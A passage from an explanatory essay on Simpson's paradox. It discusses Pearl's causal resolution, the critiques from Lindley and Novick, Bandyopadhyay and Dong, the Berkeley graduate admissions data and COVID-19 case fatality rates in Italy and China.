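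Grade inflation can produce this pattern without anyone doing worse. Suppose two C students score 400 and 450, and two B students score 500 and 550, so the groups average 425 and 525. If teachers now give a B to the student who scored 450, the averages drop to 400 and 500, although nobody's score has changed. Even if all four students then gained 10 points, both averages would still be 15 points lower than at the start. Rinott and Tam show more generally that when students with better grades tend to have higher scores, this kind of regrouping makes such a reversal natural.

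In Pearl's terms, the treatment here is the passage of ten years. The first condition of the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for anything the treatment affects, and grades fail it because teachers became more generous over the decade. Grades are also a collider, since they depend on both the year and students' ability. With more generous grading, B students in 2002 were on average weaker than B students in 1992. Standardising the 2002 average to the 1992 mix of grades adds to the error, because it gives about 495, a fall of 8 points instead of a rise of 4.

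Howard Wainer (1999), a statistician at the company that administered the SAT, described the same reversal in mathematics scores in a column for the magazine *Chance*. Between 1988 and 1998, scores fell by 2 to 4 points in every grade band while the overall average rose from 504 to 514. He pointed out that the anomaly disappears if the mix of grades is held fixed, but this also turns a 10-point gain into a 3-point loss. If teachers were giving higher grades for the same work, the loss does not mean that any student had become worse at mathematics.

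Grade inflation may not be the whole explanation. *SAT score averages of college-bound seniors, by selected student characteristics* (2006) also divides students by high school class rank. Between 1996 and 2004 the average verbal score rose from 505 to 508, yet it fell in every group except the bottom fifth of the class, which held only 1% of students. The share of students in the top tenth of their class rose from 22% to 29%. Grade inflation cannot explain that rise, because higher grades don't enlarge the top tenth of a class. Perhaps fewer students with ordinary ranks were reporting them, or the test was attracting students from different schools. In the second case, the pooled average still correctly describes how test-takers scored, but it is a poor guide to whether schools were teaching better, because the people taking the test had changed.

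### A change in the odds ratio is not a reversal

Some analysts use a simpler rule than Pearl's. They calculate an estimate with and without adjusting for a variable, and if the two results differ noticeably, they call the variable a confounder and keep the adjustment. One problem is that pooling can change an odds ratio even when both groups have the same mix, as in the earlier example where it fell from 9 to about 5.4. Analysts who follow the rule would then mistake the variable for a confounder and adjust for it.

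Suppose that a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80% among younger patients and from 20% to 50% among older ones, so that the odds ratio is 4 in both age groups. If each arm of a trial contains equal numbers of young and old, the pooled recovery rates are 65% and 35%, and

$$\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.35/0.65} \approx 3.45$$

Age is unrelated to who got the treatment, so it is not a confounder, and the adjustment formula gives 65% and 35%, the same as the pooled rates. The odds ratio changes with pooling because averaging the chances and then converting to odds gives a different result from averaging the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which pooling halves an odds ratio that is the same in every stratum, even though the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of strata.

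Both odds ratios are correct. The figure of 4 compares patients of the same age, and 3.45 compares the two arms as a whole. This effect alone cannot make a helpful treatment look harmful, because a reversal cannot occur when both arms have the same mix of ages.

The simpler rule can also lead analysts to adjust for a variable they should leave alone. In *Causal Knowledge as a Prerequisite for Confounding Evaluation*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues studied whether folic acid supplements protect babies from neural tube defects, which are malformations of the brain and spine. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.65, which suggests substantial protection. Adjusting for variables chosen by the usual statistical strategies gave an odds ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval that included 1 and so was consistent with no effect. Hernán and colleagues argue that existing knowledge of causes favoured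 the unadjusted figure.

### Whether the paradox is resolved

Pearl says that the paradox deserves to be called "resolved", and he sets three tests for any such claim. A solution must first explain why people find reversals surprising. Pearl's explanation is that they read rates as effects, for which the sure-thing principle rules reversals out. A solution must also identify the situations in which reversals can occur, and a causal diagram does this. For example, a reversal is impossible when the third variable affects the outcome but has no connection with the treatment. Finally, a solution must show which figure is correct in each situation. Pearl uses the back-door criterion for this and supports it with a mathematical proof.

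He also proposes a game for readers who distrust the proof. A challenger invents a causal story, sets up a computer simulation that produces a reversal, and tells an analyst the story but not the numbers behind it. The analyst draws the diagram and guesses whether the pooled or the stratified figures show the real effect. The challenger then simulates a randomised trial on the same imaginary population to check the guess. Pearl says the analyst will be right whatever numbers the challenger chose, as long as the structure of the simulation matches the story.

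The view that like should be compared with like leaves analysts to judge which likenesses matter. Pearl's criterion gives them a rule for deciding, and two people with the same causal diagram will apply it in the same way. It also explains why Simpson was right to choose different figures for his patients and his cards. Some critics dispute how much it covers. Several philosophers think reversals are surprising even where no causes are involved, and Dong and colleagues argue that some reversals need a causal analysis but do not come from confounding.

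A more practical difficulty is that in Pearl's game the challenger gives the analyst the correct story, while an analyst with real data has to decide which variables to draw and which way the arrows run. Leaving one variable out can change the answer, and Pearl describes a simulation in which the correct table alternates as the analyst adds one variable after another. The proof guarantees that the chosen figure is right if the diagram is right, but not otherwise, and a wrong diagram produces equally precise numbers.

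Drawing the diagram at least shows people what they disagree about. A urologist may have no opinion on adjustment formulas but can say whether surgeons chose an operation by the size of the stone. Two experts may still give different answers, and the table may be consistent with both. Suppose a nurse measured the blood pressure of Pearl's 80 patients on the day some of them started the drug, but nobody recorded whether this was before or after the first dose. If it was before, blood pressure may have influenced who got the drug, and the stratified figures count against prescribing it. If it was after, the drug may have changed their blood pressure, and the pooled figures count in its favour. The figures would be the same in either case, so the decision would depend on the nurse's memory of when the measurements were taken.

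## The view that the question and the population decide

Pearl's table of 80 patients, in which a drug does worse for men and for women but better overall, comes from Lindley and Novick, two statisticians who tried to settle such cases without referring to causes. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (a 1979 report, published as a journal article in 1981), they argued that people study a set of cases in order to say something about a further case, such as the next patient. They thought statisticians concentrate on the data and neglect its connection with the new case. In their view, the right figure depends on which past cases the new one belongs with.

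They described that connection with *exchangeability*, an idea from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Patients are exchangeable in recovery, in a doctor's judgement, if the doctor's probability for a set of results does not depend on which patient has which result. With three patients, for example, the doctor thinks it just as likely that only the first recovers as that only the third does. For results $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and any reordering $\pi$ of the cases,

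$$p(X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n) = p(X_{\pi(1)} = x_1, \dots, X_{\pi(n)} = x_n)$$

If the doctor judges a new patient exchangeable with a large number of past ones, the new patient's probability of recovery is the share of past patients who recovered. Exchangeability can also be conditional. A doctor who expects men and women to recover at different rates may still regard the men as exchangeable with one another, and the women likewise.

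Lindley and Novick's example of a diagnostic test shows why the population matters. In their data, 40% of the people who tested positive had the disease. Suppose 20% of the sample were ill, and the test was positive for 80% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. If the test works the same way in a city where only 5% are ill, only about 12% of those who test positive there will have the disease. People in the city are then exchangeable with the sample in their test results, given their health, but not in their health, given their test results.

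### The same numbers for patients and plants

Lindley and Novick used their 80 cases twice, first as patients and then as plants of a white or a black variety, with high yield replacing recovery as the outcome.

| | Drug, or white variety | No drug, or black variety |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18/30 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Women, or short plants | 2/10 = 20% | 9/30 = 30% |
| All | 20/40 = 50% | 16/40 = 40% |

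Suppose a doctor has to treat a patient without knowing the patient's sex. Lindley and Novick admit that this sounds odd, and suggest imagining a genetic trait that is hard to test for. The doctor judges the patient exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. With $R$ for recovery, $T$ for the drug, $M$ for male and $F$ for female,

$$p(R \mid T) = 0.6\, p(M \mid T) + 0.2\, p(F \mid T)$$

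In the data, 75% of the patients on the drug were men, which gives the pooled recovery rate of 50%. But the new patient's unknown sex cannot influence the doctor's decision, so $p(M \mid T)$ should be the share of men in the population, about one half. The chance of recovery is then 40% with the drug and 50% without it, so the doctor should not prescribe it.

A grower choosing a seed, by contrast, should use the pooled figures. A new white plant is exchangeable with the 40 earlier white plants in both height and yield, so it has a 75% chance of growing tall and a 50% chance of a high yield. A black plant has a 40% chance of a high yield, so the grower should plant the white variety. Black plants are more likely to have a high yield at either height, but the grower has to choose the variety before knowing how tall the plant will grow.

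### The causal knowledge behind exchangeability

The two examples persuade almost everybody, but Lindley and Novick's reasons for treating them differently sound causal. In one, the patient's sex does not affect the doctor's decision, and in the other, the plants' variety affects their height. Lindley and Novick acknowledged that the idea of a cause had entered the argument, but wrote that they chose not to use it because they knew of no satisfactory definition.

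Pearl thinks the choice was understandable, given how little causal notation existed at the time, and says Lindley later regretted it. Pearl cites Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's point that causal considerations alone had guided Lindley's judgements of exchangeability. Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* centres on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about, which matches Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Lindley and Novick wrote $p(M \mid T)$ for both, so a reader has to work out from the story which one they meant.

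The reply accounts for these two examples. Someone who did not know that variety affects height would have no reason to treat the plants differently from the patients. But exchangeability also concerns whether the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, which a correct diagram leaves open. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, calls the assumption that they do an article of faith in the medical examples. A diagram can be right about one hospital's patients even if the drug works differently for patients elsewhere.

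### Marbles in two bags

Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues go further in *Simpson's Paradox and Causality* and deny that the paradox itself has anything to do with causes. They ask why a reversal seems paradoxical, what conditions produce one and what to do about it, and argue that causation matters only to the last question. Their main example is two bags of red and blue marbles emptied into a box.

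| | Big marbles | Small marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Bag 1 | 180 of 200 red (90%) | 480 of 600 red (80%) |
| Bag 2 | 100 of 300 red (33%) | 10 of 100 red (10%) |
| Box | 280 of 500 red (56%) | 490 of 700 red (70%) |

In each bag, a higher proportion of the big marbles than of the small ones are red, but the order reverses when the bags are emptied into one box. This is surprising even though nobody thinks that a marble's size causes its colour or that being in a bag turns it red. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that people wrongly assume that an ordering of rates that holds in every part must also hold in the whole.

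Pearl replies that a reversal is only arithmetic, and becomes a paradox when it clashes with a deeply held conviction. A few counterexamples are enough to correct students who expect the average of a product to equal the product of the averages. But no counterexample removes the belief that a drug cannot harm both men and women yet help people in general, because that belief is true.

People could easily hold both the false belief about rates and the true one about drugs. The marble example shows that a reversal can surprise people even without a causal interpretation, but it doesn't show that the same mistake explains their surprise about drugs.

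Dong and colleagues object that the bags are too unusual to matter much in practice. Three quarters of the marbles in bag 1 are small, and three quarters of those in bag 2 are big. If size had no connection with the choice of bag, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. If somebody sorted the marbles by size and colour, the bag is a collider and there is a causal story after all. This is a fair point about where reversals come from, but a gambler does not need to know who filled the bags. A big marble has a 56% chance of being red if it is drawn from the box and a 90% chance if it is drawn from bag 1.

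### Reversals that confounding does not explain

Dong and colleagues have their own objections to Pearl, based on examples that do involve causes. They use "confounding" broadly, to cover mistakes about mediators and colliders as well as common causes, and still find cases confounding does not explain. One concerns the average number of offspring of selfish and altruistic animals in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
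|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 800/200 = 4 | 1,600/800 = 2 | 2,400/1,000 = 2.4 |
| Altruistic | 2,400/800 = 3 | 200/200 = 1 | 2,600/1,000 = 2.6 |

Selfish animals average one more offspring than altruists in each group but fewer overall, because most of them live in group B, where all animals have fewer offspring. Selfishness need not be why they live there, since if a few animals founded each group, one may have started with mostly altruists by luck. In Pearl's diagram for this case, the trait and the group both affect the number of offspring but are not connected to each other, and he counts that structure among those that cannot produce a reversal. This is true of the underlying probabilities, but the observed animals may still have traits unevenly split between the groups.

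Sample size matters a great deal here. Suppose that half of the patients in a trial are severely ill and that researchers randomly pick half of the patients for treatment. With eight patients, the treated group will contain at least three times as many of one kind as of the other in 34 of the 70 possible selections, or 49%. With 80 patients, an imbalance that large occurs about 15 times in a million. In the small trial, an analyst would be wise to compare patients of similar severity, even though severity had no influence on who got the treatment.

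Dong and colleagues give another example, in which the variable is badly chosen. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In their invented data, half of the people with low total cholesterol have heart disease, as do half of those with high. Among people with low HDL, however, the rates are 57.1% for low total cholesterol and 61.5% for high, and among people with high HDL they are 40% and 44.4%. HDL is a part of total cholesterol, not a cause of it, so it is not a confounder here. Asking what raising total cholesterol would do makes little sense without saying which part would rise, so they recommend studying LDL and HDL separately.

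The remaining example concerns cases that are not independent of one another. Researchers measure the heights of 20 American six-year-olds and the mathematical knowledge of 20 Chinese six-year-olds every year for six years, and pair the children alphabetically. Within any one year, an American child's height is unrelated to the paired child's score. Over the six years, both rise, so the pooled records show a strong association. Dong and colleagues attribute this association to treating the 120 records as separate cases, when each measurement depends on the same child's measurement the year before. They do not call the year a common cause, because they side with philosophers who deny that time causes anything. They propose using a separate variable for each year.

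These examples weaken Pearl's claim of a complete resolution more than they weaken his method. Dong and colleagues agree that causal reasoning explains all three. But an analyst can use a simple diagram to choose between the figures only if the variables are well defined, the cases are separate and the sample is reasonably large. Someone who drew the diagram first might never check these conditions.

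### What else the strata can reveal

Under Pearl's rule, an analyst who wants to find the drug's total effect should not divide patients by blood pressure measured after treatment. Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, thinks this dismisses the strata too quickly. He argues that a third variable, whether or not it is causal, can carry information about the relationship under study, the study's design or unobserved variables. The pooled and stratified figures are sometimes both useful, though there are also cases where neither can be trusted.

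The blood-pressure version of the table supports him. The pooled figures are right for deciding whether to prescribe the drug, but only the stratified ones reveal that it also does some harm. If another drug gave 75% of patients normal blood pressure without that harm, and blood pressure itself makes the difference to recovery, the chance of recovery would be

$$0.75 \times 70\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 60\%$$

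Someone who saw only the pooled figures would have no reason to look for such a drug. However, the 60% is only a reason to run a trial, not an established result. Lindley and Novick cite a similar warning from the psychologist Frederic Lord that their plant data don't show how much white plants would yield if somebody *made* them grow tall.

Christensen, commenting on Armistead's article, shows what the strata can reveal about the design. Every group in the table has 10 or 30 members, which he takes as strong evidence that somebody fixed the sizes in advance. The data are imaginary, but the same pattern in a real study would matter. Suppose that a researcher deliberately picked 30 tall and 10 short white plants, and 10 tall and 30 short black ones, although in the field only 40% of white plants and 20% of black plants grow tall. The expected shares of plants with a high yield are then

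- White: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%
- Black: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

The grower should now plant the black variety, although variety affects height and yield as before. The pooled figures of 50% and 40% reflect the researcher's selection. An analyst could add the selection to a causal diagram, but only after finding out how the researcher chose the plants.

### Forecasting and choosing

Christensen also separates prediction from causation. He thinks that getting predictions right matters more than believing one understands why things happen, and that only a randomised experiment can safely establish a cause. For prediction, he would use every variable known at the time of the decision and average over the others with suitable weights.

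The medical table shows how the right figure can depend on the question. Suppose that a hospital expects 800 patients next year, half of them men, and that sex is the only confounder. If patients choose for themselves as before, 400 will take the drug, and 300 of those will be men. A manager arranging aftercare for the patients on the drug should use the pooled rate of 50% and expect 200 of them to recover, and can do so without knowing whether the drug helped anyone. The standardised rate of 40% would give 160, which is 40 too few.

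A doctor deciding whether to give all 800 patients the drug needs the standardised rates. Under those rates, 320 patients would recover if everyone took it and 400 if nobody did. The pooled rates wrongly reverse these two figures.

In Lindley and Novick's terms, the manager judges next year's patients exchangeable with past ones in both sex and recovery, given their treatment. The doctor judges them exchangeable only in recovery, given their sex and treatment, because a new policy would change which patients take the drug. The manager's forecast therefore depends on patients' habits staying the same. If the hospital publishes the stratified figures and most of the men stop taking the drug, the pooled rate will no longer be a good forecast.

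A biologist who wants to know whether selfishness or altruism has become more common among the animals is asking a purely descriptive question and should use the totals. Each trait began with 1,000 animals, and altruists make up 2,600 of the 5,000 offspring, or 52%. The figures for each group better answer the separate question of how selfishness affects an animal's number of offspring.

### Who decides what the question is

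Pearl has answered most of these critics. The econometrician Aris Spanos blames reversals on statistical models whose assumptions do not fit the data. In 2016 Pearl asked how the same data could fit a model badly when the strata are called men and women but well when they are called levels of blood pressure. He made a similar reply to the statisticians Keli Liu and Xiao-Li Meng, who hold that one can avoid comparing apples and oranges without mentioning causality. Pearl thinks people need causal knowledge to tell which patients are apples. On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2018), he added that researchers who look out for the paradox still may not know what to do when they find it. That is a reasonable complaint about Armistead's advice to examine both sets of figures carefully, which does not say how to choose between them.

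Pearl's replies are strongest where somebody has to choose an action. Nobody in this debate thinks the numbers alone can settle that choice, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues agree that it requires causal knowledge. Their disagreement with Pearl matters more for reports that make no recommendation. A hospital can state how many patients on each treatment recovered without making any causal claim, and the pooled rates are a correct answer to that question.

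Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, argue that either table can be right for the same data and context, depending on what somebody wants to know. The philosopher S. Memetea objected in a doctoral thesis that Pearl's solution is incomplete because somebody has to tell the analyst which effect to look for. Pearl thought this was too much to require, since a model would have to include the investigator's aims, the law and the available alternatives. He suggested it as a goal for artificial intelligence researchers who hope to build an automated scientist, and considered the paradox resolved as long as investigators can define their own research problems.

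That condition is easy to meet when the investigator and the reader are the same person. When a hospital board asks how well the drug is doing, though, it may want a forecast or may be deciding whether to keep prescribing it, and the analyst has to guess or ask which. An analyst who prints 50% and 40% under the heading "Recovery rates by treatment" makes no claim about causes. But if Pearl is right that people naturally read rates as effects, many board members will conclude that the drug works.

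## Whether the total or the direct effect is wanted: Berkeley admissions and COVID-19 deaths

The views described so far can agree that a patient choosing a kidney stone operation needs the stratified figures, because stone size is a confounder. They differ when the third variable is a mediator. The *total effect* of one thing on another is its effect by all routes, and the *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through a named mediator. If nothing confounds the comparison, the pooled figures show the total effect and the stratified figures show the direct effect. People can have good reasons to want either. Comparing like with like gives the direct effect even when someone wants the total effect, whereas Pearl's method can find either.

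### The missing 277 women

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's 1975 paper, *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If men and women had the same chance of admission, about 1,771 women would have got in, 277 more than the actual number. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

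The calculation rests on the assumptions that the men and women who applied were equally well qualified and that where people applied had nothing to do with their chances of getting in.

Departments made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. Some of these results were probably due to chance, since a test at the 5% level would flag about four of 85 fair departments. Even the strongest evidence of bias against women was inconclusive, because if all 85 departments had been fair, there was still a 5.7% chance that at least one would look that bad.

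The second assumption was false. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and departments with a high proportion of women applicants tended to be hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues used two imaginary departments to show that a gap can then appear in the pooled figures even if every department treats the sexes identically.

To get a fair figure for the whole campus, they calculated how many women each department would have admitted at its overall admission rate, and added up the results. Write $n_{W,i}$ and $n_{M,i}$ for the numbers of women and men who applied to department $i$, $r_{W,i}$ and $r_{M,i}$ for their admission rates, and $p_i$ for the department's overall rate. The surplus of women is

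$$\sum_i n_{W,i}\,(r_{W,i} - p_i) = \sum_i \frac{n_{W,i}\, n_{M,i}}{n_{W,i} + n_{M,i}}\,(r_{W,i} - r_{M,i})$$

Departments with plenty of applicants of both sexes therefore count most. The expected number of women admitted was 1,433 and the actual number was 1,493, a surplus of 60 that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The expected number in the pooled calculation was about 337 higher, and that difference comes entirely from which departments women applied to.

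The same method gave a surplus of 24 women in 1969, a shortfall of 4 in 1970, and surpluses of 25 and 7 in the next two years, all small enough to be due to chance. Bickel and colleagues pointed out that opposite biases can cancel out and leave a total close to zero, so they also combined the five years for each department. Two of 94 departments had admitted suspiciously few women and two suspiciously few men. They thought the likely cause in one of the departments short of women was a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men. Committees that favoured women mostly seemed to be making up for long-standing shortages. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants.

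They looked for the explanation earlier in women's lives. Across 83 programmes, those that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to admit a larger share of applicants, with a correlation of 0.38. Fewer women had the required mathematics. The humanities and social sciences were crowded partly because their students took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new ones. These fields perhaps also attracted people who lacked the preparation for anything else. In the article's words, women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields with worse job prospects.

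Berkeley was apparently never sued over these figures, though many books and articles say it was. A blog post that takes the story as its title, *In 1973, UC Berkeley was sued for gender bias* (2022), describes a search for the court's opinion that found no such case. It quotes Bickel telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the associate dean of the graduate school "thought that the university might be sued". The 1975 article supports this account. Hammel, who started the investigation, was an associate dean, and the article mentions allegations of bias and a risk to federal research funds, but no lawsuit. The post lists six books and three journal articles that repeat the story. One of the books, which discusses sex bias in court cases, also describes a real lawsuit over the hiring of Berkeley's faculty, so the two may have been confused. Navarro and Foxcroft write more accurately, in *The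 cautionary tale of Simpson's paradox*, that the university was worried about a lawsuit.

### How the answer depends on the reference mix

Most later discussions use only the six largest departments, which received 4,526 of the applications. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, describes these departments as typical of the campus, except that the bias looks worse in them. *ODD*, from datascience4psych, gives their admission rates to three decimal places.

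| Department | Men | Women | Women's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.1% of 825 | 82.4% of 108 | +20.3 |
| B | 63.0% of 560 | 68.0% of 25 | +5.0 |
| C | 36.9% of 325 | 34.1% of 593 | −2.9 |
| D | 33.1% of 417 | 34.9% of 375 | +1.8 |
| E | 27.7% of 191 | 23.9% of 393 | −3.8 |
| F | 5.9% of 373 | 7.0% of 341 | +1.1 |
| All six | 44.5% of 2,691 | 30.4% of 1,835 | −14.2 |

Men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E, so the Berkeley data, the most famous example of Simpson's paradox, are not strictly a reversal. They belong to Good and Mittal's wider class because the pooled gap of −14.2 points lies outside the range of the departments' gaps.

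Since the gap between men's and women's admission rates differs from department to department, the standardised gap depends on how much weight each department gets. The University of Pennsylvania page weights each department by its share of all applicants, but an analyst could equally well use its share of male or female applicants.

| Reference mix | Men | Women | Women's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
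| All applicants | 38.7% | 43.0% | +4.3 |
| Men's | 44.5% | 51.6% | +7.1 |
| Women's | 30.2% | 30.4% | +0.1 |

Department A received 21% of all applications and women led there by 20.3 points, so it contributes 0.21 × 20.3, or 4.2, of the 4.3 points in the first row. In the other five departments together, women led by 0.1 points. Department A attracted 31% of the men but 6% of the women, which is why women's lead is large when departments are weighted by men's applications and almost disappears when they are weighted by women's. Applying the surplus method of Bickel and colleagues to these six departments amounts to using another reference mix, and gives women a lead of 1.8 points.

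These mixes answer different questions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Pearl imagined, in which all the women apply to the departments they actually chose but put "male" on the form. If the rates in the table show how each department treats the two sexes, the women's mix gives the result. About 30.2% of the women would have been admitted, compared with the actual 30.4%, so the committees' treatment of their sex made no noticeable difference to the women as a group. The men's mix gives the result of the opposite experiment, in which the men put "female" and their admission rate rises from 44.5% to 51.6%.

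An analyst could therefore correctly calculate either that departments were neutral or that they favoured women by seven points. A woman who wants to know whether the committees treated women like her worse than men would naturally use the figure for women's own applications. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.0 to +3.2 points, which rules out a direct effect close to the size of the pooled gap, but only if the men and women who applied to each department did not differ in other ways.

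### What the direct effect leaves out

Department is a mediator if a person's sex influences where they apply. This influence presumably runs through upbringing, schooling and career expectations. Pearl, in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, suggests that readers uncomfortable with treating gender as a cause think of hormones instead, but for university applications the social influences matter more. The diagram then has one path directly from sex to admission and another through the choice of department. No arrow points into sex, so among people who applied, the pooled gap of 10 points across the campus is the total effect.

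In Pearl's terms, dividing applicants by department is a mistake when estimating the total effect of sex on admission, but it is right when asking whether a committee would have treated the same application differently if it had come from a man. Bickel and colleagues asked the second question. They defined discrimination as letting an applicant's sex influence the decision when it had no bearing on qualifications.

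A small direct effect does not show that a university treats women fairly. A department can discourage women from applying by advertising to men or by treating its existing women students badly, and the harm then appears in women's choice of department. Women had some reason to be cautious about Berkeley. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Committee on Senate Policy* says that in 1969 the committee drew attention to differential treatment of women in the academic community and noted that only 15 women were full professors. The university also influences how many students each department can admit. If it gave less money to subjects that women prefer, women would have a lower chance of getting in even if every admissions committee were fair.

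Under American law, a disadvantage that operates through a mediator can still be unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that the jobs needed a diploma. The Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful. An analyst who compared only applicants with the same education would have removed the effect that the court objected to.

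The choice of department differs from the diploma rule because applicants made it themselves, and a department cannot admit people who have not applied. Whether that makes the indirect effect fair depends on why they chose as they did, which the admissions data do not record.

### Kruskal's objection

In an exchange with Bickel published in 1977, the statistician William Kruskal argued that controlling for department gives the wrong answer if another variable affects both which department people apply to and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence. Bhadane and colleagues, who describe the exchange, add the example of technical skill, which can lead someone to choose a particular department and also improve their chances there.

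In a hypothetical engineering department, women applicants have had to overcome more discouragement than the men, so fewer poorly prepared women apply.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 150/200 = 75% | 52/80 = 65% |
| Less prepared | 105/300 = 35% | 5/20 = 25% |
| All applicants | 255/500 = 51% | 57/100 = 57% |

The department admits women 10 percentage points less often than equally prepared men, but its overall admission rate is 6 points higher for women. Signs of discrimination could therefore appear in the pooled figures, disappear within departments, and reappear when applicants are also matched on preparation. This can happen even if preparation does not differ between men and women across the university as a whole. Department is a collider on the path sex → department ← preparation → admission, so dividing applicants by department creates an association between sex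 and preparation.

Bickel and colleagues admitted that their assumption that male and female applicants were equally qualified was false in its broadest sense, because fewer women had studied mathematics. They considered checking it with test scores and undergraduate grades but saw enormous practical difficulties.

The objection threatens the result more in some departments than in others. If good preparation raises an applicant's chances by 40 percentage points, as in the invented example, the women's lead in department D disappears once the share of well-prepared applicants is about 5 points higher among women than among men. In department A, the share would have to be about 51 points higher. A modest difference in preparation could therefore hide some discrimination in most of the six departments, but in department A the difference would have to be extreme.

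Bhadane and colleagues took the objection further and asked what the six-department data can establish if hidden variables may affect both the choice of department and the decision to any extent. They assumed that nothing hidden affects sex along with either of the other two. If a person's sex $s$ then has no direct effect on admission, every department $d$ must satisfy an inequality that Pearl derived in 1995:

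$$\max_s P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_s P(d, \text{rejected} \mid s) \le 1$$

For each sex, the two probabilities are the share of applicants who applied to the department and were admitted, and the share who applied there and were not. A violation would prove a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data and found no violation, but passing the test does not prove there was no direct effect. They concluded that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data.

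That result was certain before anyone looked at the admissions decisions. A department's sum can never exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. That total is highest for department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied, so no department's sum could have exceeded 0.44. The data would still have passed if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The range of possible direct effects is correspondingly wide. For department A, Bhadane and colleagues' bounds run from 84 points against women to 80 points in their favour.

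The test does not account for how plausible an explanation is. If a university admitted every man who applied and none of the women, few people would accept hidden differences in ability as the explanation. The test is useful here because it shows that the case for Berkeley's fairness depends on an assumption about applicants' qualifications that neither the pooled nor the stratified figures can check.

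### COVID-19 deaths in Italy and China

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people compared countries by case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases in which the patient had died. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares a Chinese report of 17 February 2020 with an Italian one of 9 March. The table combines the five youngest age groups.

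| Age | Deaths per case, Italy | Deaths per case, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1/1,785 = 0.1% | 64/20,755 = 0.3% | 22% | 46% |
| 50–59 | 3/1,453 = 0.2% | 130/10,008 = 1.3% | 18% | 22% |
| 60–69 | 37/1,471 = 2.5% | 309/8,583 = 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 114/1,785 = 6.4% | 312/3,918 = 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 202/1,532 = 13.2% | 208/1,408 = 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
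| All ages | 357/8,026 = 4.4% | 1,023/44,672 = 2.3% | | |

Fatality was higher in Italy overall, but higher in China in every ten-year age group except children under ten, none of whom had died in either country. People aged 70 or over made up 41% of cases in Italy and 12% in China.

Age is a mediator in von Kügelgen and colleagues' diagram because the country influences its patients' ages, and age affects whether they die. The remaining arrow, from country to death, covers every other way the country affects deaths, including hospitals, equipment, air pollution and public policy. The researchers call this combination the country's "approach" and divide the difference between the countries into three effects.

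- The total effect of changing from China to Italy is the difference between the pooled rates, +2.2 points.
- The direct effect keeps the ages of China's patients but uses Italy's death rates. Fatality would fall from 2.3% to 1.5%, a change of −0.8 points.
- The indirect effect keeps China's death rates but uses the ages of Italy's patients. Fatality would rise from 2.3% to 5.6%, a change of +3.3 points.

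The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.5 points instead of 2.2 because the direct effect depends on which country's ages the analyst uses. With the ages of Italy's patients, the direct effect is −1.1 points, which added to 3.3 gives 2.2. In the COVID-19 data, the choice of reference mix changes only the size of the gap, because no age group had a higher death rate in Italy, whereas at Berkeley it decided whether there was a noticeable gap at all.

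A health ministry that wants to know how many of its confirmed patients are likely to die needs the pooled rate. A 75-year-old who has just tested positive needs the rate for their age group. A government deciding whether to copy another country's approach needs the direct effect, ideally calculated with the age distribution of its own patients, as von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest for Spain.

But copying Italy based on the March figures would have been a mistake. Three days later, the Italian death rates had risen to 9.6% for people in their seventies and 17.0% for those aged 80 or over, both above the Chinese rates, so the reversal was gone. By 19 March, the direct effect had changed sign. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this coincided with reports of a health system close to collapse in northern Italy, but say they can only speculate about the cause.

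The delay between diagnosis and death is probably another part of the explanation. The number of Italian cases rose by two thirds in those three days, so many of the patients in the first report had only just tested positive, and some of those it counted as alive would later die. The low Italian rates of 9 March may be due more to how new the outbreak was than to how well doctors were treating it. By late May, the total effect had reached 11.4 points, while the indirect effect had stayed between 3 and 3.5, so most of the later difference was not due to age.

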